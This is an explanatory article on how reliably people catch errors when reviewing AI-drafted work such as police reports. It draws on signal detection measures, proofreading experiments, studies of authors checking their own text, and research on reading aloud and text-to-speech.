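# How reliable human review is as a safeguard over AI-generated work

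## What human review must catch and how its reliability is measured

Human review is the practice of having a person check what an AI system has written, recommended or programmed before anyone acts on it. It is one of the most common safeguards against machine error, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call such oversight effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that test, the effectiveness of review depends on how many errors the reviewer finds, and which ones. Errors here means ordinary mistakes, not output that somebody designed to fool the reader.

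Police reports are a good example because an officer's signature turns an AI draft into an official record. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes how products sold in the United States work. The officer types in facts, answers questions aloud or uploads a body-camera recording, and the software writes a draft. The officer then reads it, changes whatever seems wrong and signs. Prosecutors may use the report to decide whether to charge someone, and the officer may rely on it in court months later.

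In December 2025 one such program, in Heber City, Utah, produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. The camera's microphone had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). That error was harmless because nobody would sign such a report, but a less absurd one might get through. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave experienced police officers prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, and asked them to make corrections. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, the officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing machine-written text and were doing a university exercise, so the result is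 a warning rather than an estimate of what officers on duty would miss.

### Several jobs under one name

"Review the draft" is a vague instruction. An officer could follow it by looking for spelling mistakes or by playing back the recording and comparing it with the text line by line, and these two checks would find quite different problems.

The translation industry has separate names for these jobs. The international standard ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), defines five of them. A *check* is the translator's own examination of the finished translation. In *revision*, a reviser compares the translation with the source text. In *review*, which the standard defines narrowly, a reviewer reads only the translation and judges whether it suits its purpose. *Proofreading* is examining the revised text and applying corrections before printing. *Post-editing* is editing and correcting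 the output of a machine translation.

Suppose a contract gives a tenant thirty days' notice and the translation says thirteen. The sentence is grammatical and thirteen days is not an absurd notice period, so a proofreader will probably miss the error, and a monolingual reviewer who knows a great deal about leases may miss it too. A reviser can catch it by comparing the translation with the original. The ISO standard accordingly requires revisers to have every competence of a translator plus experience in the field, whereas reviewers must be specialists in the subject. An organisation that buys a review, believing it to be a revision, has no protection against this kind of error.

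The officer with the AI draft most resembles a post-editor. The 2015 standard defines post-editing but excludes it from its scope, and the second edition, which ISO is developing, keeps the exclusion. The definition covers a person who corrects machine-produced text, but not a translator who is still composing the text and decides whether to use a machine's suggestions along the way.

Outside translation, "review" usually covers all of this and more. Four jobs recur:

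- **Proofreading** for surface errors, such as spelling, grammar and missing words. The reviewer needs only the text and the rules of the language.
- **A source check**, which compares a statement with the document, data or recording that it claims to rest on.
- **Judging a recommendation.** Gaube and colleagues give the case of a tool that marks suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. There is no original text to compare; the radiologist has to read the scan and reach a view.
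- **Testing technical work**, above all computer code, where the reviewer can run the thing and see what happens.

Someone who is good at one of these may be poor at another, so the number of spelling mistakes people catch can't be used to estimate how many false knives they catch.

### Counting what a reviewer finds

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of errors that the reviewer finds. An error the reviewer doesn't find is a *miss*. A *false alarm* is correct material that the reviewer marks as wrong. *Prevalence* is the share of items that contain an error before review, and the *residual error rate* is the share of accepted items that still contain one. People who depend on the documents care mostly about the residual error rate, although the detection rate is quoted more often.

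If 50 of 1,000 machine-written documents contain one serious error each, the prevalence is 5%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 70% catches 35 of the bad documents and misses 15. If the reviewer also raises a false alarm on 10% of the 950 sound documents, they wrongly flag 95 and pass 855. The reviewer therefore accepts 870 documents, 15 of them wrong, for a residual error rate of 1.7%.

So the review has cut the error rate to about a third of what it was. It has also created more work, because someone must handle the 130 documents it sent back, and 95 of them, nearly three in four, have nothing wrong with them.

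The residual error rate depends on the machine as much as on the reviewer. If 20% of the documents are wrong, and the same reviewer still catches 70% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct documents, the accepted pile contains 60 errors in 780 documents, or 7.7%. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That gain is large, but neither number would apply to software that made fewer or different errors.

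### Why a high catch rate proves little

Detection rates alone can't show whether a reviewer is reliable, because a reviewer who rejects every document would score 100%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI checking tools, the best of which caught 71. Litvak states that the study did not measure false positives, so the result can't show whether that tool distinguishes errors from sound work or flags most of what it checks.

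Signal detection theory is a framework that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. In this framework, each item gives the reviewer a weak or strong impression that something is wrong. Wrong items give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer has to decide how strong an impression must be before objecting.

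Two separate quantities follow. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells wrong from right, that is, how far apart the two groups lie. The *criterion* is where the line falls, or how readily the reviewer objects. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of people's skill with AI, give the standard formulas. Write *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, and let *z* convert a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

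sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong work from correct work. *c* is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily. For the reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, *z*(*H*) is 0.52 and *z*(*F*) is −1.28, which gives a *d′* of 1.81 and a *c* of 0.38. This reviewer distinguishes wrong work from correct work fairly well but is somewhat reluctant to object.

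If a manager tells this reviewer to be stricter, the reviewer can raise the detection rate from 70% to 90% by objecting more often. But *d′* is still 1.81, so the reviewer is no better at telling flawed documents from sound ones, and the false-alarm rate rises to 30%. The table compares this case with two others, all using the same 1,000 documents. In one, a reviewer flags 70% of documents at random without reading them. The other uses rates from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings.

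| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Sound documents flagged | Documents accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 870 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Same sensitivity, stricter | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 670 | 5 (0.7%) |
| Flags at random | 70% | 70% | 35 | 665 | 300 | 15 (5.0%) |
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 22 | 95 | 883 | 28 (3.2%) |

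The random flagger has the same detection rate as the first reviewer, but one in twenty of the documents it accepts is still wrong, the same as before the review. A reviewer with the experts' rates, which give a *d′* of about 1.13, would remove less than half of the errors.

A reviewer's detection rate can look almost perfect even when the reviewer rejects most correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The evidence of the fault was always on the screen. Pooled across the five models, the detection rate was between 99% and 100%. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and that figure rose to 96% as the researchers attached longer accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work.

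How strict ought a reviewer to be? It depends on prevalence and on the stakes. Under the rule that Peh and colleagues set out, the reviewer should object once the evidence is β times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a sound one, where

β = (sound items ÷ wrong items) × (stakes on a sound item ÷ stakes on a wrong item)

and the stakes are the value of deciding correctly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. In the example there are 950 sound documents to 50 wrong ones, a ratio of 19. If the stakes are equal, the reviewer should object only when the evidence favours an error by 19 to 1. If a wrong document matters a hundred times as much as a sound one, β drops to 0.19, and the reviewer should object even to passages that are probably fine. The reviewer with 70% and 10% has in effect drawn the line at about 2, which would suit a case where the stakes on a wrong document are roughly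 ten times higher. For a misspelt street name that is too strict. For the knife it is probably far too lax.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. The AI Act uses the term for overtrust in AI outputs, and Langer, Lazar and Baum list among the requirements of Article 14 that overseers stay aware of this tendency in themselves. In signal detection terms, a reviewer who trusts too much may still be able to see an error but demand too much evidence before objecting. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation can shift an analyst's threshold in this way, and that two systems may lead to equal overall performance while pushing people towards different mistakes. Training people to recognise errors therefore does little for a reviewer who already recognises them but lets them pass.

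### What a dependable safeguard would need

The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human "does not inherently ensure better outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). An organisation could rely on human review as a safeguard only if three conditions held.

Measuring a reviewer's reliability requires both the detection rate for the kind of error that matters and the false-alarm rate. Missed errors leave no record, so an organisation that counts only corrections cannot tell whether a low count means that the AI made few errors or that the reviewer missed them. Even a test with known errors gives only a rough estimate if it is small. A reviewer who finds 35 of 50 known errors has a measured detection rate of 70%, but because of chance variation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

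The detection rate also has to hold over time and under real working conditions. A test on a quiet morning is weak evidence of how well a reviewer will check the two-hundredth document of the week. A decline would also be hard to notice from the number of documents flagged. If the detection rate in the worked example falls from 70% to 50% while false alarms stay the same, the reviewer flags 120 documents instead of 130, but the errors among the accepted documents rise from 15 to 25.

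Finally, the reviewer must catch the machine's most harmful errors. Suppose that five of the 50 errors are serious and the other 45 are minor. A reviewer who catches 35 minor errors and no serious ones is not much of a safeguard, but has the same 70% detection rate as a reviewer who catches all five serious errors and 30 minor ones.

There is some reason to expect the bad case. The frog was absurd, which made it both easy to catch and harmless, while the knife was plausible enough that an officer could miss it and a suspect could be hurt by it. Reviewers may also miss omissions. In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that none of the AI tools caught were all pieces of information deleted from the papers. People may have the same trouble, since, as *For the record* points out, finding an omission means recognising what is absent. Axon's Draft One, a program that writes police reports,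 uses the body camera's audio but not its video, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Its draft can therefore leave out anything that happened in silence, which the officer then has to remember.

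## Which errors proofreaders miss, and whether authors can check their own work

Readers often overlook a missing or repeated *the*. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions*, Huang and Staub (2021) asked people whether anything was wrong with sentences like "Amanda jumped off swing and landed on her feet." They noticed the missing *the* 67% of the time, but noticed an extra *the* ("jumped off the the swing") only 46% of the time. They were paying attention, since they caught about 90% of repeated nouns ("the swing swing") and almost never objected to a correct sentence.

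Proofreading is easy to measure because a psychologist can plant errors, count how many a reader finds, and then change the text, the instructions or the reader. Most of the planted errors are typos, which AI systems seldom make. But people review AI drafts with the same reading habits that make them miss a doubled *the*. The experiments are also relevant to whether the person who produced a text should check it.

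### How skilled reading hides errors

Researchers who track readers' eyes have found that skilled readers look directly at most words, linger on rare ones and tend to slow down almost at once when a word doesn't fit. Huang and Staub consider the reading researcher Kenneth Goodman's 1967 theory of reading mostly wrong. Goodman described reading as a "psycholinguistic guessing game", in which a skilled reader samples a few cues from the page and guesses the rest, which would explain why people miss misprints.

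Readers predict upcoming words and skip some of them, but rarely on a guess alone. They usually see the expected word just to the right of where they are looking, clearly enough to confirm the guess. So skipping explains only part of why readers miss errors in function words, the small words such as *the*, *to* and *of* that hold a sentence together. Even when readers looked directly at both copies of a doubled *the*, their detection rate rose only to 66%.

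Huang and Staub favour an explanation based on inference. Readers want the message that the writer intended, and both the writer's typing and the reader's own eyes can garble it. The best guess at the message then follows from Bayes' rule:

*P*(intended | perceived) ∝ *P*(intended) × *P*(perceived | intended)

The first factor on the right is how likely anyone is to mean such a thing. The second is how likely that message is to end up looking like the words perceived. When both are high, readers repair the sentence in their heads. In "The mother gave the candle the daughter", they tend to supply a missing *to*, because a mother is far more likely to give a candle to her daughter than the reverse, and a *to* is easy to drop. They are much less willing to ignore the *to* in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers seldom insert a *to* by accident.

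A hypothetical example shows why a doubled *the* is so hard to catch. Suppose writers double a word once in 10,000 times, and readers mistakenly see a single, short *the* as two once in 1,000 times. When a reader seems to see *the the*, it is then ten times more likely that the page has only one. A noun is longer and harder to see double. If readers make that mistake only once in 100,000 times, a noun that looks doubled is ten times more likely to be doubled than single. Readers don't do this calculation, but they behave roughly as if they did.

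Readers seem to repair the sentence before they become aware of any error. When people missed a doubled *the*, the researchers could not distinguish their eye movements from those of people reading a correct sentence. Huang and Staub propose that readers recognise words one at a time and then fit each into the sentence. Usually they fit each word in immediately, but sometimes they recognise a second word before fitting in the first, and can then take the two in whichever order makes sense. In "The boy on sat the school bus", a reader may swap *on* and *sat* without their eyes stopping. This is a hypothesis, and recordings of brain activity might yet reveal a trace of the error that eye movements don't.

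In signal detection terms, the reviewer seems to have no evidence of this kind of error to weigh. Telling reviewers to flag anything even slightly odd won't help if nothing seems odd. Reading more slowly may help a little. Adults who read more slowly caught somewhat more doubled *the*s and swapped words, but the correlations were weak (0.26 and 0.34), and pace made no difference to how many omissions they caught. Seven- and eight-year-olds, who read very slowly and rarely skipped the crucial words, found only 18% of the doubled *the*s.

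### Which errors get through

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, used a task closer to ordinary proofreading. They gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore, adapted from Wikipedia, with 40 misspellings, ten repeated words and ten missing words. The students, who knew they would be asked about the content afterward, found 83% of the misspellings, 48% of the repetitions and 52% of the omissions. They averaged fewer than three false alarms each.

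A second group, told to concentrate on errors and not worry about understanding, did hardly any better. The researchers presented the task to a third group as a comprehension test and added that they would appreciate it if readers circled any typos. The rates dropped to 71%, 31% and 34%, excluding the 14 of 63 students who circled nothing. So people can apparently read for sense and for errors at the same time if both are part of the job, but they find far fewer errors if they think of corrections as a courtesy.

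Readers missed more misspellings in words they expected. After *solar*, which leads readers to expect *system*, 87% spotted *systim*; after *cosmos*, which does not, 91% did. Detection was lowest, at 77%, when a predictable word had the wrong vowel in an unstressed syllable, compared with about 86% for words that were hard to predict. Students also missed more errors in predictable words when errors were all they were looking for. The effect is modest, but it is a disadvantage when reviewing AI drafts. A language model generates words that are likely in their context, so its prose is presumably full of the predictable wording that readers check least closely.

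Proofreaders miss more spelling errors when the error is itself a real word. In experiments at the University of California, San Diego, readers caught 89% of non-word errors, such as *trcak* for *track*, and 81% of real-word errors, such as *trial* for *trail*. Their sensitivity, *d′*, was 3.05 for non-words and 2.53 for real words. Those are good scores, but the readers checked one sentence at a time and knew they were looking for spelling errors. Spellcheckers remove most non-words before anyone reads a text, and AI drafts contain few to begin with, so reviewers are left mostly with the errors that are harder to catch.

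In their research review *What impacts success in proofreading*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) conclude that homophone errors, such as *sea* for *see*, are generally harder to detect than ordinary misspellings. They are hardest to detect when the correct word is both common and predictable, and in one set of experiments the difficulty persisted among people who had already read a correct version of the text. People also tend to miss misspellings that preserve a word's outline, such as those that replace one short letter with another. But Mouthaan and Vitello found only three proofreading studies of such effects, and most of the people in the experiments they reviewed were undergraduates, so professional proofreaders may well do better.

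The order of difficulty isn't fixed, either. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) gave 62 younger and older adults three minutes to check each of two passages, which had about 235 words and 16 errors each. These readers found more of the homophones than of the misspelled long words, and did worst on verbs in the wrong form or tense. Rows in the table below are comparable if they come from the same researchers, but only roughly comparable otherwise, because the readers had different amounts of text, time and warning.

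| Kind of error | Detection rate | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | about 90% | Huang and Staub |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | about 86% | Huang and Staub |
| Missing *the* | 67% | Huang and Staub |
| Repeated *the* | 46% | Huang and Staub |
| Misspelling | 83% | Harris and Perfetti |
| Missing word | 52% | Harris and Perfetti |
| Repeated word | 48% | Harris and Perfetti |
| Misspelled word of one or two syllables | 71% | Hargis and colleagues |
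| Homophone | 59% | Hargis and colleagues |
| Misspelled word of three or four syllables | 48% | Hargis and colleagues |
| Wrong verb form or tense | 38% | Hargis and colleagues |

Readers can miss errors of meaning even when they know the truth. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Moses, like Noah, is a patriarch from the early books of the Bible, and everything else in the question fits the story, so people accept the whole without testing each part. Hargis and colleagues mention similar earlier research in which people asked to detect anomalies were prone to miss phrases such as "surviving dead".

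Part of the difficulty is that no single word is wrong on its own. The reader has to combine several, and this takes more attention than spotting a misspelling, as Shafto, in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, points out. In Shafto's experiment, 24 older adults matched 24 younger ones on spelling errors but did worse on errors of grammar and meaning, above all in difficult passages. (Hargis and colleagues found no such gap between their age groups, so age is poor grounds for choosing a reviewer.)

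When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. False statements in AI drafts are often easy to miss for the same reasons, because their spelling and grammar are correct and they closely resemble the truth. Even a reviewer who knows the subject may not notice them. A reviewer who checks each name is much more likely to catch the error than one who reads only for the general meaning.

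### Finding one error and missing the next

Finding one abnormality on a medical image can make a radiologist more likely to miss another. Researchers have called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that people are satisfied with the first find and look less hard for others. In *Satisfaction of Search (SOS) impacts proofreading performance*, Barach (2018) tested whether this also happens with typos. People looked for misspelled words while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Sometimes there was one typo, and sometimes there were two, one easy to spot, such as *mjaor*, and one harder, such as *mitsake*.

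*Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) found that people were less accurate when there were two typos. After finding the easy one, they spent less time looking at the hard one, were less likely to return to it and finished sooner. Their speed counts against a rival theory that the first find occupies working memory and leaves less of it for the rest of the search, since one would expect an overloaded reader to slow down. The experiments included paragraphs as well as word lists, so the effect is not confined to isolated words.

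This suggests that an absurd error in an AI draft could make a reviewer more likely to miss a subtle one. An officer who finds a frog in the police report and deletes it may feel that the checking is done. Evidence from typos can't establish whether this happens with false statements, but guarding against it takes little effort. A reviewer can run the spellchecker first, so that catching easy errors doesn't leave them feeling finished, and reread from the top after finding any later error.

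### How proofreaders rate their own work

Hargis and colleagues found that their readers overestimated how many errors they caught. Before starting, the readers predicted on average that they would find 64.6% of the errors, and after finishing they estimated that they had found 65.6%. They had found 53.4%. In a passage with 16 errors, they thought they had missed five or six, but they had missed seven or eight.

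Participants were as overconfident about the second passage as about the first, so doing the task didn't help them judge their own performance. Older participants judged theirs no more accurately than younger ones. The eye-tracking results make this less surprising, because people can't count errors they never noticed. A reviewer who reports catching nearly everything may be sincere, but an organisation that wants to know the detection rate will have to measure it another way.

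Older adults who said they were more motivated to do well found more errors (a correlation of 0.53), though this correlation was weaker among younger adults. Interest in the subject made no detectable difference.

### Author or outsider

Writers often hear that they cannot proofread their own work because they will see what they meant to write. The inference theory gives this some support, since an author knows the intended message better than anyone, which makes the first factor in the formula as high as it can be. But authors may also have an advantage, because a reader who already understands a text does not need to work out what it means and has more attention left for the words.

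Early experiments supported the second view. In 1983 the psychologist B. A. Levy had people read correct versions of short passages several times and then look for misspellings in those passages. They found about 10% more errors than people who had not read the passages before. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, showed that people checked familiar text faster and more accurately, and concluded that they processed it more efficiently without neglecting the look of the words or their meaning. Levy, Newell and colleagues, in *Processing Changes Across Reading Encounters*, found that people sped up with each reading without getting worse at detecting non-words. Familiarity also helped them catch real words in the wrong place, such as *sail* for *sale*, so they can't just have been scanning for strange-looking strings of letters.

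None of those readers had written the text, however, and writing a text may affect proofreading differently from reading it. A 1993 experiment compared the two. Students spent half an hour writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, some proofread their own essay, to which the researchers had added errors ("The best part of student like is socializing"). Others proofread a fellow student's essay, either after reading a correct version three times or without having seen it before. Students proofreading their own essays found about 20% fewer errors than those who had already read a correct version of someone else's. Those who had read a correct version found about 7% more errors than those who hadn't seen the essay before.

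This is the best evidence for the familiar advice, but it is weaker than it looks. Each condition had only ten people, so one or two poor proofreaders among the authors could have shifted the result noticeably. The 20% figure also comes from comparing authors with people who had read a clean copy three times, which a real outsider would not have. Compared with readers who had never seen the essay, the authors' shortfall works out at roughly 13 or 14%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two weeks between writing and checking, authors did as well as the people who had studied another student's essay. The researchers concluded that the problem was extreme familiarity with the text rather than having written it.

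Later results are mixed. Harris and Perfetti describe experiments in which people who had typed out a passage became better at noticing misspellings in it, while people who had written their own essay based on it did not. This partly fits the 1993 result, since writing cancelled the benefit of familiarity. But in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool*, 36 people searched for a particular letter in their own essay and in someone else's, and they missed fewer letters in their own. Searching for a letter isn't proofreading, but it does test whether authors stop looking at the words, and these authors looked more closely at the words in their own essays.

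An experiment published in 2009 gave people a passage of their own and a passage by someone else, after a computer program had changed small function words in both into other real words, which a spellchecker would have had trouble catching. People were better at finding the errors in their own passage. The researchers' explanation was that an error introduced by someone else stands out in a text one knows well. They also suggested that changing the look of the typescript can weaken this advantage, so people who change the font to see their work with fresh eyes may be making errors of this kind harder to find.

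The most recent comparison, a pair of eye-tracking experiments published in 2022, had mixed results. In the first experiment, authors found 88.6% of the planted errors and outsiders found 83.3%. The *p*-value was .059, which means that if authors and outsiders were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 6% of such experiments, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the second experiment, authors who had first studied their own essay found 82.8% of the errors, while people who had studied someone else's essay found 88.8%. Expressed in the same way as the 1993 figures, authors found about 6% more errors than outsiders in the first experiment and about 7% fewer in the second.

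Across the experiments, authors have a small and inconsistent disadvantage in finding typos in their own work. It appears when they have just written or reread the text, and when the other readers know the text too. It disappears after two weeks, and in some comparisons the author does better. The kind of error matters far more than whether the reader is the author. Readers who caught nine in ten repeated nouns missed more than half of the doubled *the*s. An organisation worried only about typos gains little by forbidding authors to check their own work, and would do better to make them wait before checking.

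These proofreading experiments tested whether authors could find errors that other people had planted in their prose, so the results may not apply to mistakes the authors make themselves. Someone who believes that *accommodate* has one *m* will type it that way and see nothing wrong when reading it back.

### When the mistake is in the thinking

Authors can catch a slip of the finger by comparing the page with what they meant to write. This check doesn't reveal a misspelled *accommodate* if the author believes the spelling is correct. It also misses errors of reasoning, because the author has written what they intended and the intention is wrong. For example, someone might build a spreadsheet believing that a discount comes off before tax when the contract says after. However many times they check the formula, it will match what they meant to enter.

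Psychologists have some evidence on how people judge their own faulty reasoning, though it comes from puzzles rather than spreadsheets. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people are asked the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The question is from a three-item test on which students at Michigan State University averaged 0.79 correct answers. People who get such questions wrong rate them as easier than people who get them right do, so the people who most need to check their answers are the least likely to think they should.

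People do sometimes correct their own mistakes. Many who answer five cents say they first thought of ten, and one line of arithmetic is enough to expose the error. An outsider might not do better, because ten cents occurs to most people, and a reader who sees it written down might well accept it. An outsider's advantage is probably that they don't share the author's assumptions, and it will be greatest if they work out the answer before looking at the author's. The proofreading experiments don't show how large that advantage is. But their reassuring results don't justify relying on self-review for calculations, plans or arguments, where what the author intended may itself be wrong.

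### The person who wrote the prompt

People who check a draft they requested from an AI system are partly like authors and partly like outsiders. They know what the text is for and roughly what it ought to say, but they did not choose the words. None of the experiments above involved machine-written text, so what follows is inference from them.

The 1993 students showed a deficit because they had just written the essay. Someone who prompts an AI has written only the prompt, so they should not have that deficit on a first reading. They should also lack the author's advantage in the 2009 experiment, because an odd word can't stand out against wording they have never seen. So they are probably about as good at catching typos and clumsy sentences as anyone else new to the text. That changes if they spend an hour asking for revisions and rereading each version, because they may then know the draft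 almost as well as if they had written it.

Knowing what a draft was meant to say helps a reviewer catch obvious departures from it. A manager who asked for a polite refusal will notice an acceptance. But this knowledge may hurt when the draft is nearly right, because a reader who is sure of the intended message may mentally correct the text without noticing. If the manager wanted to say that the offer is *not* open to contractors and the draft omits the *not*, the manager may read the sentence as if the word were there. An outsider would take the sentence at face value, but couldn't tell that it was wrong without knowing what the manager wanted.

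Much of what an AI system adds is material the user never had in mind. Someone who asks for a summary of a lease wants the correct notice period but may not know what it is. If the summary says thirteen days, they can't check that against memory, just as a monolingual reviewer can't check a translation against the original. A police officer checking an AI-written report is better placed because they were at the scene.

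Sometimes the mistake starts in the prompt. A user who wrongly believes that the discount comes off before tax may say so when asking for the spreadsheet, and the system may build it that way. The user is then in the same position as an author checking their own error of reasoning, because the formula matches what they believe. Waiting two weeks before checking the formula won't help. Someone who holds a different belief about the discount has to check it, or the user has to compare it with the contract.

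## Reading aloud and text-to-speech as checking aids

Writing teachers often tell students to read a draft aloud before handing it in. UNC Writing Center's *Reading Aloud* calls this "one of the most powerful proofreading techniques around" for native speakers of English. Silent readers often correct a sentence in their heads without noticing the error, and hearing the text might prevent this by drawing their attention to the words on the page instead of the words they expect. Microsoft Word and other programs now include text-to-speech, which reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, so anyone reviewing an AI draft can listen to it if they have the time.

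The evidence that hearing a text helps people check it is mixed. In one pair of experiments, people found more errors in English passages when they read them aloud. But when professional translators corrected machine translations, speech software slowed them down and made no clear difference to the quality of their work.

### Three different procedures

Reviewers can read the text aloud themselves. This slows them down, makes them pronounce every word, including the small ones that silent readers skip, and lets them hear the result. But they may still correct errors without noticing. Someone who sees "jumped off swing" and understands "jumped off the swing" may well say the missing *the*. *Why?*, a writing handbook page, suggests reading from the last sentence to the first, so that the reader gets no sense of the overall message and is less likely to fill in missing words. That is plausible,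 but it would also make it harder to notice that one paragraph contradicts another.

Another person can do the reading. Print shops once employed copyholders to read the author's manuscript, or "copy", aloud while the proofreader followed the printed proof and listened for differences. Reproof's *You, too, need a copyholder* quotes the instruction to proofreaders in the 1906 Chicago *Manual of Style*, "Do not read to your copyholder", since the reading was the copyholder's job. This method checked the proof against its source. If a colleague reads out the draft itself, the listener has no second version to compare it with.

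Text-to-speech software can also do the reading. It reads the words as written, without correcting them, so the listener can hear a doubled or missing *the*. But it reads a broken sentence smoothly, whereas a person might stumble and alert the listener. It also keeps the same pace when the listener stops paying attention.

Reading aloud and text-to-speech may help by slowing reviewers down, by forcing them to take in every word, or by letting them hear errors as well as see them. If slowing down is enough, other ways of slowing reading should work equally well. And if people can pronounce words while thinking about something else, reading aloud doesn't guarantee that they take in every word.

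### Whether a voice keeps the reader's attention

People's minds can wander while they read aloud. In *Thinking one thing, saying another*, Franklin, Mooneyham and colleagues (2013) had 74 students read a shortened Sherlock Holmes story, half of them aloud and half silently. Fifteen times during the story, the students answered an on-screen question about whether their minds had been wandering. Those reading aloud said yes 32% of the time, compared with 21% for silent readers. They also took about 14% longer over each sentence, but did about as well on the comprehension questions (57% correct, against 54% for silent readers).

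Twenty-six people listened to recordings of two readers whose minds had wandered half the time, and could tell when this was happening only slightly better than by guessing. So a reviewer who asks a colleague to read a draft aloud can't count on noticing when the colleague has stopped thinking about it.

Another experiment published that year had the opposite result. In *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013), 211 students each read one passage from a popular science book aloud, read a second silently and listened to a recording of a third. Their minds wandered 51% of the time when listening, 36% when reading silently and roughly 24% when reading aloud.

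Varao Sousa and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict. One is that the Sherlock Holmes readers saw one sentence at a time and had to press a key for the next, which interrupted the rhythm of speech and left gaps for other thoughts. The other is that the experiment compared different people, so one group may have happened to contain more daydreamers. When Varao Sousa and colleagues compared different people in their own data, using only the first passage each student read, the difference between reading aloud and silently was no longer statistically significant.

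The larger experiment is the better guide to review because it showed whole pages and compared each student with themselves. It gives some evidence that reading aloud helps people concentrate. But the listeners, who had only a blank screen to look at, also remembered the least, which is a reason to be wary of playing a draft through headphones while doing something else. Neither experiment tested people who follow the text while software reads it aloud.

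Reading aloud helps people remember what they read. Psychologists call this the *production effect* and have found it many times with lists of words. *Reading text aloud benefits memory but not comprehension* (2024) extended the research to passages from reading tests. In four experiments, people read some passages aloud and others silently, then answered multiple-choice questions. Reading aloud consistently helped with questions about what the passage said, but not with questions that tested whether they had understood it.

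Better memory could still help a reviewer. Someone who remembers that page two gave the delivery date as 4 May is more likely to object when page nine gives it as 14 May. But there is no sign that reading aloud would help them notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

### Finding errors in English prose

Results on attention and memory are only indirect evidence, since none of those readers were looking for mistakes. The most direct test comes from Cushing and Bodner's *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)* (2022). Nebel describes the second of its two experiments in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*. People checked some passages silently, some aloud and some in Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read. Each passage contained only one to five errors, all in grammar or word choice and of kinds that a standard spelling and grammar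 checker is less likely to find.

The errors in this experiment were rare, and the spellchecker would not have removed them, so the task was more like reviewing an AI draft than most proofreading experiments are. According to Nebel, people did "far better" when reading aloud than in either of the other conditions. But readers could find these errors from the wording alone, so the experiment didn't test whether reading aloud helps people notice that a grammatical sentence is false.

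The hard-to-read font Sans Forgetica didn't help, which suggests that speaking or hearing the words helps readers catch errors in some way beyond slowing them down. Such a font should also slow readers and disrupt the automatic processes that carry them past errors. However, it may not have slowed people as much as reading aloud did.

*Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* reviews thirteen studies of whether Sans Forgetica helps people learn. The results for single words are mixed, but the font did not help people remember or understand longer passages. Mouthaan and Vitello found little evidence that typeface affects proofreading. They found more consistent evidence that larger characters, up to a point, and wider line spacing help. Enlarging a draft is therefore more likely to help a reviewer than switching to an unusual font.

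Cushing and Bodner's participants didn't notice that reading aloud had helped them. They rated reading silently and reading aloud as equally good for proofreading both before and after the task. An organisation that lets reviewers try reading aloud and then asks whether it helped may drop a method that works.

In a project at California State University, Northridge, students with learning disabilities drafted an essay and then proofread one third of it without help, one third while another person read it to them, and one third while software read it aloud and highlighted each word on the screen. They found the largest share of errors with the software. It helped most with capitalisation, spelling, usage and typing errors, while the human reader helped most with a category that covered grammar and mechanics.

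The voice can't explain all of the results, because software pronounces *london* and *London* alike. Students who noticed more missing capitals with the software probably did so because its highlighting drew their eyes to each word, while the human reader gave them nothing similar to follow. The experiment supports following highlighted text while listening, but it doesn't show that a synthetic voice is better than a human one.

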